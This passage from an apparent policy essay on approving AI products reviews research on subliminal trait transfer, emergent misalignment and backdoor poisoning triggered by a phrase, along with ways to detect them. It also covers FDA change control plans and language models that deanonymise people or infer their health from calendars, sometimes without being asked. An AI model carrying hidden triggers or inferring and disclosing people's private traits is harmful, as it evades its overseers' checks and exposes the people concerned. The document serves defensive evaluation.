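In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. They found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the model's weights.

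Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this account five months later in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the smallest adapters transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a student with all its weights trained named cats as its favourite 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with a rank-1 adapter. Adding more sequences strengthened the effect, and full training needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 adapter to acquire the preference. Adapters are common in the fine-tuning services that developers sell to customers, so even an effect limited to LoRA would be relevant to many of the products that an approver sees.

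Van der Weijden and colleagues hoped that Ministral's resistance might show how to avoid the problem. But I'm cautious about certifying a model as immune, because resistance can depend on the training recipe.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that two Llama models barely responded to the standard procedure. With 16 random tokens added to the system prompt during training and testing, both models picked up the teacher's preference.

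The evidence has other limits. Nature Asia reports the original researchers' caveat that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and that nobody yet knows how more complex ones would transfer. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) points out that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples. Most demonstrations also use datasets that researchers built to produce the effect, although Hu and colleagues cite early signs of something similar in ordinary data. An approver has good reason to believe that the mechanism is real, but much less evidence about how often it harms a commercial product.

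### Visible faults with unexpected reach

The data in subliminal learning look harmless, but data with an obvious fault can also mislead a reviewer, because the damage may appear outside the task they cover. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the narrow task of writing insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the change as broad but uneven, since some questions bring out much worse answers than others. They also found that training shifted the models' internal activity in similar ways on the training task and on the unrelated questions, which suggests that the models use some of the same internal processes for both.

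Nief and colleagues recount a milder example, in which models trained on old-fashioned bird names sometimes took on the persona of someone from the century the names came from. None of the names was wrong, but the models generalised from the collection in a way their trainers did not intend.

Data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful documents into training data, raises a different problem because those documents can be rare in a very large dataset. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million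 and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each one's data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

Poisoning with 100 documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

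Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might take more documents. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The study is strong evidence that percentages are a poor measure of safety, but it does not show that 250 documents could compromise a finished commercial chatbot.

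### What an inventory or a file scan would find

A data inventory lists the datasets with their sources, sizes and licences, and the checks that the supplier ran. For the owl experiment, an accurate entry might read "10,000 number sequences, written by a model, filtered for format". An ordinary code scanner could flag many of the flaws in the insecure code, but a reviewer who read its report would probably expect the model to write bad code, not to give harmful advice about other subjects.

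Inspecting a sample of the documents is no better at finding rare ones. Suppose the largest models' 260 billion tokens were divided into 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. An auditor who drew 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of picking any of the 250 poisoned ones, and would need to draw about three million to have a 95% chance. Sampling, which China uses in registering generative AI, can show what most of a dataset is like but cannot rule out a rare item. Software that checked every document might well have caught the gibberish in this study, but a list of numbers would contain no such obvious sign.

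A scan of the model file can find hidden executable code, and a digital signature can show that nobody has altered the file since the supplier signed it. Both checks are worth running, but neither detects a trait learned in training. The adapter that made a student model choose cats 87% of the time is a valid file of numbers, as is an adapter with no such effect, so a scan for malicious code gives no reason to reject either.

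### Better records of where data came from

When a model wrote the training data, the approver needs to know which model and version it was, what instructions it was given, and whether it shares a starting point with the model trained on the data. Provenance records, which trace where data came from and what happened to it, would help if they included these details, but an ordinary inventory often lists only the dataset's name.

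A shared starting point should raise concern, but its absence does not rule out transmission. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a related effect can cross between model families through ordinary-looking answers. None of the data filters tested stopped it reliably, and audits of the finished model detected it only some of the time. The paper recommends combining provenance records with audits of both data and models. Feng and colleagues report that later investigation found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, and that human readers and AI judges could often identify them. A trait is therefore harder for a reader to detect in the number lists, although the lists transmit it to fewer student models.

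Records also need to cover how the data was selected. Hu and colleagues used an existing method to choose 25,000 pairs of answers from a collection of 740,000, according to how well each pair agreed with a hidden instruction to flatter the user. Training on these pairs made models more sycophantic than training on a random selection. The source was a genuine public dataset, so an inventory that named it would have been accurate but would have omitted the selection that caused the increase.

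The most basic weakness is that suppliers can record only what they know. A developer that has not noticed an unwanted trait in its teacher model will honestly report that the data came from a model with no known problems.

### Comparing the model with its starting point

If the approver can obtain the weights from before and after fine-tuning, comparing them is more promising than inspecting the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites work in which researchers found the implanted preference by comparing a model's internal activity before and after training.

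Egan and colleagues go further and look for a trait that nobody has named in advance. They use one teacher to generate several datasets on different tasks, then train a separate copy of the original model on each dataset and record how its weights change. A trait that the teacher puts into every dataset should appear about equally in each weight update, while skills should vary between datasets.

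Suppose three datasets push the model in a "skill" direction by 1, 9 and 5 units, and in an "owl" direction by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8. The average update is 5 units of skill and 1 of owl. Dividing each average by the variance across datasets gives about 0.5 for skill and 50 for owl, so the more consistent trait dominates. The researchers can exaggerate that direction until the model mentions owls in unrelated conversations, identify the trait from those mentions, and then remove it. In tests on animal preferences, this worked with almost no loss of task performance.

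The calculation always produces some direction, whether or not a harmful trait exists, so a person has to interpret the result. It also requires access to the teacher and the original weights, which the buyer of a hosted product seldom has. A comparison with the original model can reveal only what fine-tuning added. If poisoned documents had affected the original model, both models would have the fault and the comparison might not show it.

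### Using a model to read the data

Hu and colleagues found that the number lists do contain a trace of the preference that a model can read. Their method searches for the system prompt under which the original model would most likely have written the data, then has the model put that prompt into words. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. Most of the other prompt-search methods they tried never identified it, including one in which a capable language model read examples and proposed candidate prompts.

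The method also found the trait in data that had failed to change the student, so a developer could use it to detect a trait before a different training recipe transmits it. On randomly chosen preference data, it almost always returned generic prompts, which suggests that it does not find traits everywhere. It can still add false details. For example, one recovered prompt about flattery included a warning about carbohydrates. A single prompt may also capture only the strongest influence in a dataset, and the researchers tested the method mainly on data they knew contained an influence.

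### What behavioural tests need to cover

A tester can test the finished model without access to its data or weights, but has to ask the right questions in the right setting. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, the student named wolves in about 98% of its answers. With no system prompt the figure was 13%, not far above the original model's 9%, and with Qwen's usual prompt it was under 1%. A laboratory that tested the model without the customer's system prompt could have found almost no sign of the preference.

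Test results also depend on the form of the question. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when given everyday requests such as telling a story. They recommend asking both kinds of question. Testers should also look for unusual behaviour in general. In the Zurich experiments, Qwen students trained on numbers from animal-loving teachers gave a proper answer only about half the time, compared with 99% for the control student. A tester could notice this without knowing which animal to ask about.

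Hidden triggers are harder to find this way, because a model that misbehaves only after a particular phrase can pass any number of trials that omit the phrase. The 3/*n* bound then applies only to conversations without it.

Most buyers will have to rely on the supplier for the deeper checks. The company that wants the meeting assistant could ask which models wrote or selected the fine-tuning data, whether the supplier compared the product with its starting model, and what the comparison showed. It could also run its own tests with the exact system prompt that staff will use. The supplier would need to repeat the comparison after every new round of training, even when the changes were approved in advance under a plan like those the FDA accepts for medical devices.

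## FDA change control plans: approving what a medical device may learn later

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, including software that reads scans or warns nurses that a patient is deteriorating. It bases each decision on one version of the product. If the product contains a trained model, the maker will usually want to retrain it on data from more recent or more varied patients. Retraining can change how the device responds to any patient, including the kinds of patients it already handled well.

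Even an unchanged model can gradually become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and treat different mixes of patients. This is called drift. The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and the tests they must pass. The FDA approves those changes together with the device.

### When a software change needs a new submission

Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (the predicate). Devices with no predicate can use the De Novo route, and higher-risk devices need premarket approval.

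A manufacturer with 510(k) clearance must file again before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval, which needs a new application for almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

In a 2016 draft, the FDA explained how this applies to software. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, an update that only strengthens cybersecurity would typically count as minor and need no new 510(k). Most updates that only return a device to its cleared specifications would not need one either. A new 510(k) is likely to be necessary if the change could create a hazard, calls for a new safety measure or affects how the device works clinically. The FDA issued the final version, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software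 Change*, in 2017.

Companies usually retrain a model to change its clinical performance, so retraining often requires an FDA submission. A company that retrained every three months could have to file four submissions a year.

The FDA proposed change control plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details, and the current edition is from August 2025. The guidance is not binding, and no maker has to have a plan. But a maker that departs from an authorized plan would generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which is illegal, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

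### The three parts of a plan

In the first part, the description of modifications, the maker lists each change it intends to make. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. These might include retraining for better accuracy, accepting images from another brand of scanner, or adapting the model to a group of patients for whom data used to be scarce. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will install the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. All the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

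In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker chooses the measures, statistical tests and pass marks before it has any results. It must keep the test data separate from the training data and should generally draw the two from different sites. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest one. If a version fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it records the failure and does not release the change.

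The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Suppose one update makes an alarm less sensitive to brief disturbances, and another lets it accept a sensor that produces noisier readings. Each might be safe alone, but together they could silence real alarms.

### A worked example: an intensive care alarm

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a device monitors heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, while sensitivity (the share of real emergencies that the device detects) must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

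The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is three percentage points, so the floor is 87%. The retrained model detects 895 of 1,000 emergencies in the test data, or 89.5%. For a measured share *p* and *n* cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is 89.5% ± 1.9 points. The lower end is 87.6%, so the model passes. If the maker had tested only 200 emergencies and the model had detected 179, the sensitivity would still be 89.5%, but the lower end would be 85.3% and the model would fail. A maker therefore can't pass simply by running a test too small to reveal a problem.

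Comparing each version with the original device also matters. If the maker compared each version only with the previous one, five updates could each lose three percentage points of sensitivity without exceeding the limit, and sensitivity would fall from 90% to 75%.

If the retrained model meets both conditions, the maker can update the labelling, inform users, file the evidence and release the new version without asking the FDA again. In the FDA's second scenario, false alarms and sensitivity stay the same, but the maker notices that the retrained model can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the maker needs a new submission, because the plan did not include that use or any method for testing such predictions.

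In that scenario the maker happened to notice the new ability. The planned tests measure only false alarms and sensitivity, so they could easily miss other unexpected changes, including an unwanted trait learned from training data.

The FDA gives similar pairs for other devices:

| Device | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Skin lesion software for doctors** | Running on two more smartphones with cameras that meet the plan's minimum specifications | Using images from a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
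| **Software that recommends ventilator settings** | Retraining for patients with a particular condition and testing as planned | Making the same change but using a different reference standard, meaning a different way of deciding the right answers |
| **Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays** | Detecting more misplaced tubes and supporting more X-ray machines | Also detecting collapsed lungs, even with equal accuracy |

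The ventilator example shows that permission depends on the test as well as the change. A maker that cannot follow the agreed test probably has to return to the FDA, even if the retrained model looks better.

### Devices that keep learning in use

A maker can retrain a model in its own laboratory, test the result and release a new version. Between releases the model is "locked", meaning that use does not change it. A device can instead update its own model automatically as it is used on new patients, which the FDA calls continuous learning.

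The FDA will consider plans for both. For automatic updates, it suggests that makers limit how far the model may change and urges them to discuss the plan with the agency before filing. Devices that update automatically are harder to approve because a new version could be used on patients before anyone has looked at its test results. If each hospital's copy learns separately, national test results may not be accurate for any of them.

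In practice, the FDA has authorized mainly locked models. In its report on the December 2024 guidance, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as locked. *AEGIS*, an October 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, still describes such devices as "generally locked". The FDA's willingness to consider continuous learning therefore seems largely untried.

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, is a locked model that was updated under a change control plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the FDA authorized the plan along with the original device. The retrained model had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient could appear in both the training and test data. Before deploying the new version, the maker had to check that it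 was not worse for particular subgroups.

### How this differs from patching software

A change control plan is much like a good patching process. The maker numbers its versions, tells users what changed and may prepare to restore the previous version. A hospital can check which version it is running.

When a programmer patches a security hole, though, the specification normally stays the same, so a reviewer can check that the hole is closed and that everything else still works as specified. A reviewer would learn very little about patients by comparing a retrained model's weights with the old ones, and the new alarm could pass every file check yet miss more emergencies than before. The plan therefore also sets limits on measured performance.

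A change control plan resembles the Air Force's continuous authorization, but the FDA also approves a pass mark for the model in advance. The Pentagon's guide does not include one.

### Can makers judge their own updates?

The obvious criticism of these plans is that the maker runs the tests, keeps the results and decides whether its own update has passed. The FDA does not see the results before release. If the maker later files a new submission, the FDA expects a summary of the earlier changes but does not intend to review their adequacy again. A company that has spent months on an update has an incentive to interpret a borderline result generously.

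A defender of the plans can reply that makers also supply the test evidence in an ordinary submission. Under a plan, the FDA does not check the results, but it has already reviewed the method and the pass mark, which makes it harder for the maker to choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. The maker must also keep the evidence under the FDA's quality rules. Competitors cannot use the updated version as a predicate until the FDA has cleared it in a later submission, which limits how far a bad update can affect the approval of other devices.

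I find this reply fairly convincing for a single test but less so for repeated attempts. In the alarm example, a model with a true sensitivity of exactly 87% would have about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker tried 20 such models and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. An outside reviewer who saw 19 recorded failures would be suspicious of a pass on the twentieth, but under the plan nobody outside the company has to look at those records before release. A protocol could reduce this problem by limiting how many retrained models the maker may try on the same test data.

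### Does authorization predict later performance?

The number of authorized AI devices has grown quickly. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 authorizations from 1995 to June 2026, 977 of them since the start of 2023. Of the total, 96.2% were 510(k) clearances. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found change control plans in only 28 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%), and 15 of the 28 were in radiology.

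A 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing, in which researchers follow new patients instead of using stored records. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined documents for 717 radiology devices authorized up to June 2024. Only 33 (5%) had undergone prospective testing, and only 56 (8%) had been tested with a human user. The second figure is worrying because a radiologist may ignore a correct warning or trust a wrong one, and testing the software alone would not reveal either problem.

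Evidence about patients' health is even scarcer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives the figures in its title and warns that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next, because a new device needs only to match a predicate that may have had little clinical testing. A change control plan can inherit the same weakness. If the original device's 90% sensitivity was measured on unrepresentative data, keeping an update within three points of that figure on similar data does not show that the update works well elsewhere.

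*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled, a median of 1.2 years after authorization. Researchers found reports of clinical performance studies for 13 of the 43. An evaluation cited in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found publicly reported studies for about half of AI devices in general. If that share applied to all 903 devices, the recall rate would be about 3% for devices with a reported study and 7% for those without.

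That difference fits the idea that clinical testing catches problems early, but doesn't establish it, because devices with and without published studies differ in other ways, including their age and purpose. Recalls are also a crude measure of a model's performance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* lists physical hazards and loss of function among the causes of recalls, as well as diagnostic errors, so a recall need not mean that the model was inaccurate.

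A low recall rate doesn't prove good performance either, because recalls happen only after somebody notices a problem. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture gradual decline, which is not a reportable event. None of these figures separates devices with change control plans from those without, so they can't show whether the plans lead to safer updates.

### Monitoring devices in use

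In its guidance on change control plans, the FDA asks makers how they will detect falling performance in particular groups of patients, how they will track wrong diagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events, and whether they have criteria for withdrawing an update. In January 2025 the agency issued broader draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. *From Bench to Bedside* explains that the draft discusses plans for detecting drift and responding to safety problems after a device reaches patients.

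This monitoring is harder than recording whether the software is running. If a nurse responds to an alarm and the patient remains stable, the hospital may never know whether the treatment prevented an emergency or the alarm was false. Someone has to determine the right answer for a sample of cases, which can require experts to review them long after the event.

### Generative AI devices

Generative AI produces new text or images, so its performance is harder to measure against a pass mark than that of an alarm, which either sounds before an emergency or does not. A summary of a patient's record might contain no errors of fact but leave out an allergy, or mention it where a busy doctor will miss it. The maker would have to define and score such failures before it could promise that a retrained model would not produce more of them.

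At the FDA's January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), officials confirmed that makers of generative devices can use change control plans, but said the guidance had no specific recommendations for them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan does not give a maker general permission to replace the model. This could be a problem for a company that builds its device on a hosted model, which the supplier can replace at any time.

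On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices and asked for comments on how to assess these devices for risk, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that explains a condition to a patient would probably need less evidence than one that can order treatment. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the general approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

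The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. At the 2025 webinar, officials advised makers of generative devices to discuss a proposed plan with the agency before filing it.

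## Identifying people from ordinary text: what a system can infer from permitted data

The FDA can set a pass mark for an alarm because the maker has stated in advance what the alarm should detect. A language model can also draw conclusions that nobody listed, including conclusions about personal details that people never stated.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) made the first thorough measurement of this ability in *Beyond Memorization*. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and asked nine models to guess each writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre.

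GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess 85.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. Two of the researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles, work that would cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20.

The 85.5% measures agreement with the researchers' own labels, which were made carefully but may sometimes have been wrong. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to mention personal details. Still, the clues were often subtle. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55% after a commercial tool had deleted every place name it could detect.

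### From guessing traits to naming people

Enough traits together can identify one person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could do this with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They chose users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that they could check the results, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search identified 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

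In larger tests, the models had to match a profile with one of thousands of candidates or decline to answer. Precision is the share of a model's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of findable people whom it correctly identifies. The table shows recall at 99% precision for the models and for an older statistical method first used to identify people in anonymous Netflix ratings.

| Matching task | Candidates | Recall, language models | Recall, older method |
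|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users across different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| One Reddit user's comments before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | About a third | Almost none |

The film fans were hard to match because most of them left so little information to compare. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had discussed only one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had discussed ten or more.

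These results probably overstate the danger to careful people. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who links a forum account to a professional page may not have cared much about anonymity.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews about using AI at work, each based on a real person who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. The five best of 15 model configurations each identified 47% to 48% of these people. Wen and Li also verified 43 matches (3.4%) among 1,250 real interviews, even though Anthropic had removed identifying details before releasing them. The true number may be higher because the real interviews have no answer key.

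Removing more detail gives only limited protection. Wen and Li masked the named entities in a sample of transcripts that models could identify, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) looked at whether AI providers could work out who had written anonymised prompts, and found that rewriting the text made a negligible difference.

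A model may also identify someone without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents two tables of ten records each. One table was anonymised, and exactly one person appeared in both. The user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. Depending on the type of clue, Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. There were only 20 cases for each type of clue, so the percentages are rough.

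### Why permission to read the data is not enough

Suppose the meeting assistant can read a team's calendar and messages, and finds four things about an employee called Dana:

- She has blocked out every third Thursday since February.
- She works from home on the Friday after each one.
- She has asked to skip a crowded trade fair "for now".
- She has handed her client flights to a colleague until July.

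Anyone on the team is allowed to read all of this. The manager asks who should lead the summer launch, and the assistant recommends someone other than Dana because she "appears to be having medical treatment". The pattern fits chemotherapy, but it would fit about as well if she were taking her father to chemotherapy.

As in the example of the employee who might resign, the access controls worked. Encryption kept outsiders from reading the scheduling data, but the assistant had to read it decrypted to do its job. A data-flow diagram would show scheduling data going to the model and an answer going to the manager, which is the route the company approved. No medical record existed until the model wrote its answer, so a rule against opening medical files would have had nothing to block. Threat modelling, in which reviewers consider who might attack the system and how, would not have helped either,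 because there was no attacker.

### How an approver could test for inference

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant's replies reveal sensitive information about its user. The researchers wrote memories for fictional users and added records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, religion or financial distress. An assistant then handled a routine task, such as booking a hotel, and a second model predicted the attribute from the reply alone. The researchers repeated the test without the sensitive records and subtracted the predictions that were still correct.

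When told not to overshare, three of the five assistants named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. But the second model could still guess it in 16% to 25% of cases from hints, such as a request to a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. Huang and colleagues counted a case as a leak if any of five replies gave the attribute away, and they allowed three guesses per reply, so a single email would leak less often than these rates.

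An approver could adapt the method to the meeting assistant as follows.

1. List the conclusions that would hurt somebody if the wrong colleague learned them, such as an illness, a pregnancy, debts or plans to leave.
2. Invent employees, so that the right answers are known and no real person is exposed. Plant indirect clues in their calendars and messages. Make a copy of each employee without the clues, and include some whose clues have an innocent explanation, as with Dana's father.
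3. Ask the product direct questions about these attributes, and also ordinary questions about staffing and scheduling.
4. Compare its answers with a baseline, meaning the score that somebody would get by guessing without the clues.
5. Give the product's emails and summaries to a reader who has seen nothing else, and ask what that reader can work out.

Suppose the reader guesses the attribute correctly from 50 of 200 outputs with clues and 10 of 200 without them. The clues then raise the rate of correct guesses by 20 percentage points, from 5% to 25%.

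The approver should run these tests on the deployed product, because its instructions, stored memory and search tools all affect what it reveals. A product that refuses to name someone may still have found the name. When Wen and Li added a privacy instruction, correct identifications fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it in a search. If the product saves its search results, the name may be in a log that other staff can open.

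Privacy instructions can also make a product less useful, so the approver should measure that effect. In the experiment with two tables, such an instruction cut Claude 4.5's linking on ordinary requests from 77% to 7% and lowered its success at the task from 97% to 92%, a trade many companies would probably accept.

### Why base rates matter

An assistant can do well in such a test and still be wrong about most of the people it names. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 employees have a certain illness. The assistant names 9 of them, but also names 5% of the 990 healthy employees, or about 50 people. Only 9 of the 59 people it names (15%) are ill. If the tester had used equal numbers of ill and healthy employees, about 95% of the people named would have been ill.

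Overall accuracy is also misleading. The assistant classifies 949 of the 1,000 employees correctly, but a program that always answered "healthy" would classify 990 correctly and reveal nothing. The tester therefore needs to report precision and recall at a realistic rate of illness. Correct and false identifications both do harm here, since 9 people have their illness revealed and about 50 are wrongly thought to be ill.

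The same arithmetic applies to identifying people. Lermen and colleagues' main tests assumed that everybody had a match among the candidates, which is seldom true in practice. They give a formula for the general case:

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the share of people who have a match. *T* and *W* are the shares of those people whom the model matches correctly and wrongly. *F* is the share of people without a match whom the model matches to somebody. If *T* is 50% and *W* and *F* are both 1%, precision is 98% when everybody has a match but only 33% when one person in 100 does.

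An attacker can compensate by acting only on the surest matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a model could find at least 9% of findable people at 90% precision. This estimate deserves caution because they tested about 5,000 people without a match, and the formula gives 90% precision only if the model matched none of them to anybody. Even then, by the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 0.06%, which would put precision below 2%.

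### Inferred data in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, such as data about health, religion and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that these categories include data that reveal this information only indirectly.

In a case from Lithuania, people in public service had to publish declarations of interests that named their partners. law.co.il's *EU Court Takes a Broad View of the Term "Special Categories of Data"* (2022) explains that a partner's name lets readers infer something about the person's sex life or sexual orientation, so the court treated the name as special category data. According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the test is whether data are "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information. An organisation that processes such data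 must satisfy Article 9 of the GDPR as well as the ordinary requirements of Article 6.

On this reading, Dana's calendar entries might count as health data even though they mention no illness. The ruling could also come to cover more data without any change in the law, because better models can infer sensitive facts from records that used to reveal none.

Three years before the ruling, *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) called inferences "economy class" personal data. The GDPR gives people rights to see, correct, delete and object to the use of their data, but these rights are much weaker for conclusions others draw about them. The court had also limited data protection law mainly to the information that goes into a decision, so people had to rely on other laws to dispute the resulting judgement.

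"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage a reputation, or are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, an organisation would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant to the purpose, and that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards. The right would have to be balanced against trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business.

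An assistant that is right about 15% of the people it names would fall far short of the reliability requirement. A general-purpose assistant also creates a problem for the proposal, because a company can't justify in advance an inference it never planned to make. With a test like the one above, the company could at least learn which inferences to expect. The 2022 ruling strengthened the protection of sensitive data but did not create the right that Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted.

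The EU is revising the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes or other stand-ins. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission.

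### People and older statistics also infer

A perceptive colleague might have guessed the same thing about Dana, and statisticians drew sensitive conclusions about people long before chatbots existed. Wachter and Mittelstadt noted in 2018 that Facebook usage data could reveal susceptibility to depression. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) found that even simple classifiers could often infer attributes such as gender and country of origin from Reddit comments more accurately than a naive guess.

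On tidy data, older methods can identify people almost as well as a language model. When Ko and colleagues supplied eight slightly altered film ratings and a pool of 1,000 Netflix users, the older method found the right person about 98% of the time and GPT-5 99% of the time. A company that accepts perceptive colleagues and ordinary analytics might reasonably ask why an assistant should face a stricter test.

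*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses a philosophical form of the objection, the principle that somebody who waives her privacy over some information also waives it over anything others infer from it. If that principle is right, Dana waived her privacy over her secret when she shared her calendar.

The main reply is that models work far more cheaply and at a larger scale than a skilled investigator, even though, as Lermen and colleagues accept, they use the same signals. Staab and colleagues' human readers needed about 13 minutes per profile. At that rate, profiling 1,000 employees would take over 200 hours. Hardly any manager would spend that long finding out who is ill, but an assistant could infer this while answering a question about staffing.

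Older statistical methods usually needed a specialist and structured data. In a 2018 contest to infer a writer's sex from tweets, the best specialised program scored 82.2%. Staab and colleagues reported 90.2% for GPT-4 on a similar set of tweets, although nobody had trained it for the task.

The philosophical objection is also weaker once we consider the effort an inference takes. When Dana shared her calendar, a colleague would have needed real effort to piece together her health from it, and agreeing to that small risk is different from agreeing to automatic analysis. Not every inference is objectionable, since the assistant has to infer things to be useful, such as who is probably free on Monday. The approver can concentrate the testing on conclusions that would hurt somebody.

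## Song lyrics in a model's weights: what a system retains

In the last section's example, the assistant created the claim that Dana was ill. A system can also retain the exact words it was given. In November 2025 a German court had to decide whether two language models had retained song lyrics this way, and whether the result legally counted as a copy.

### Nine songs and some simple questions

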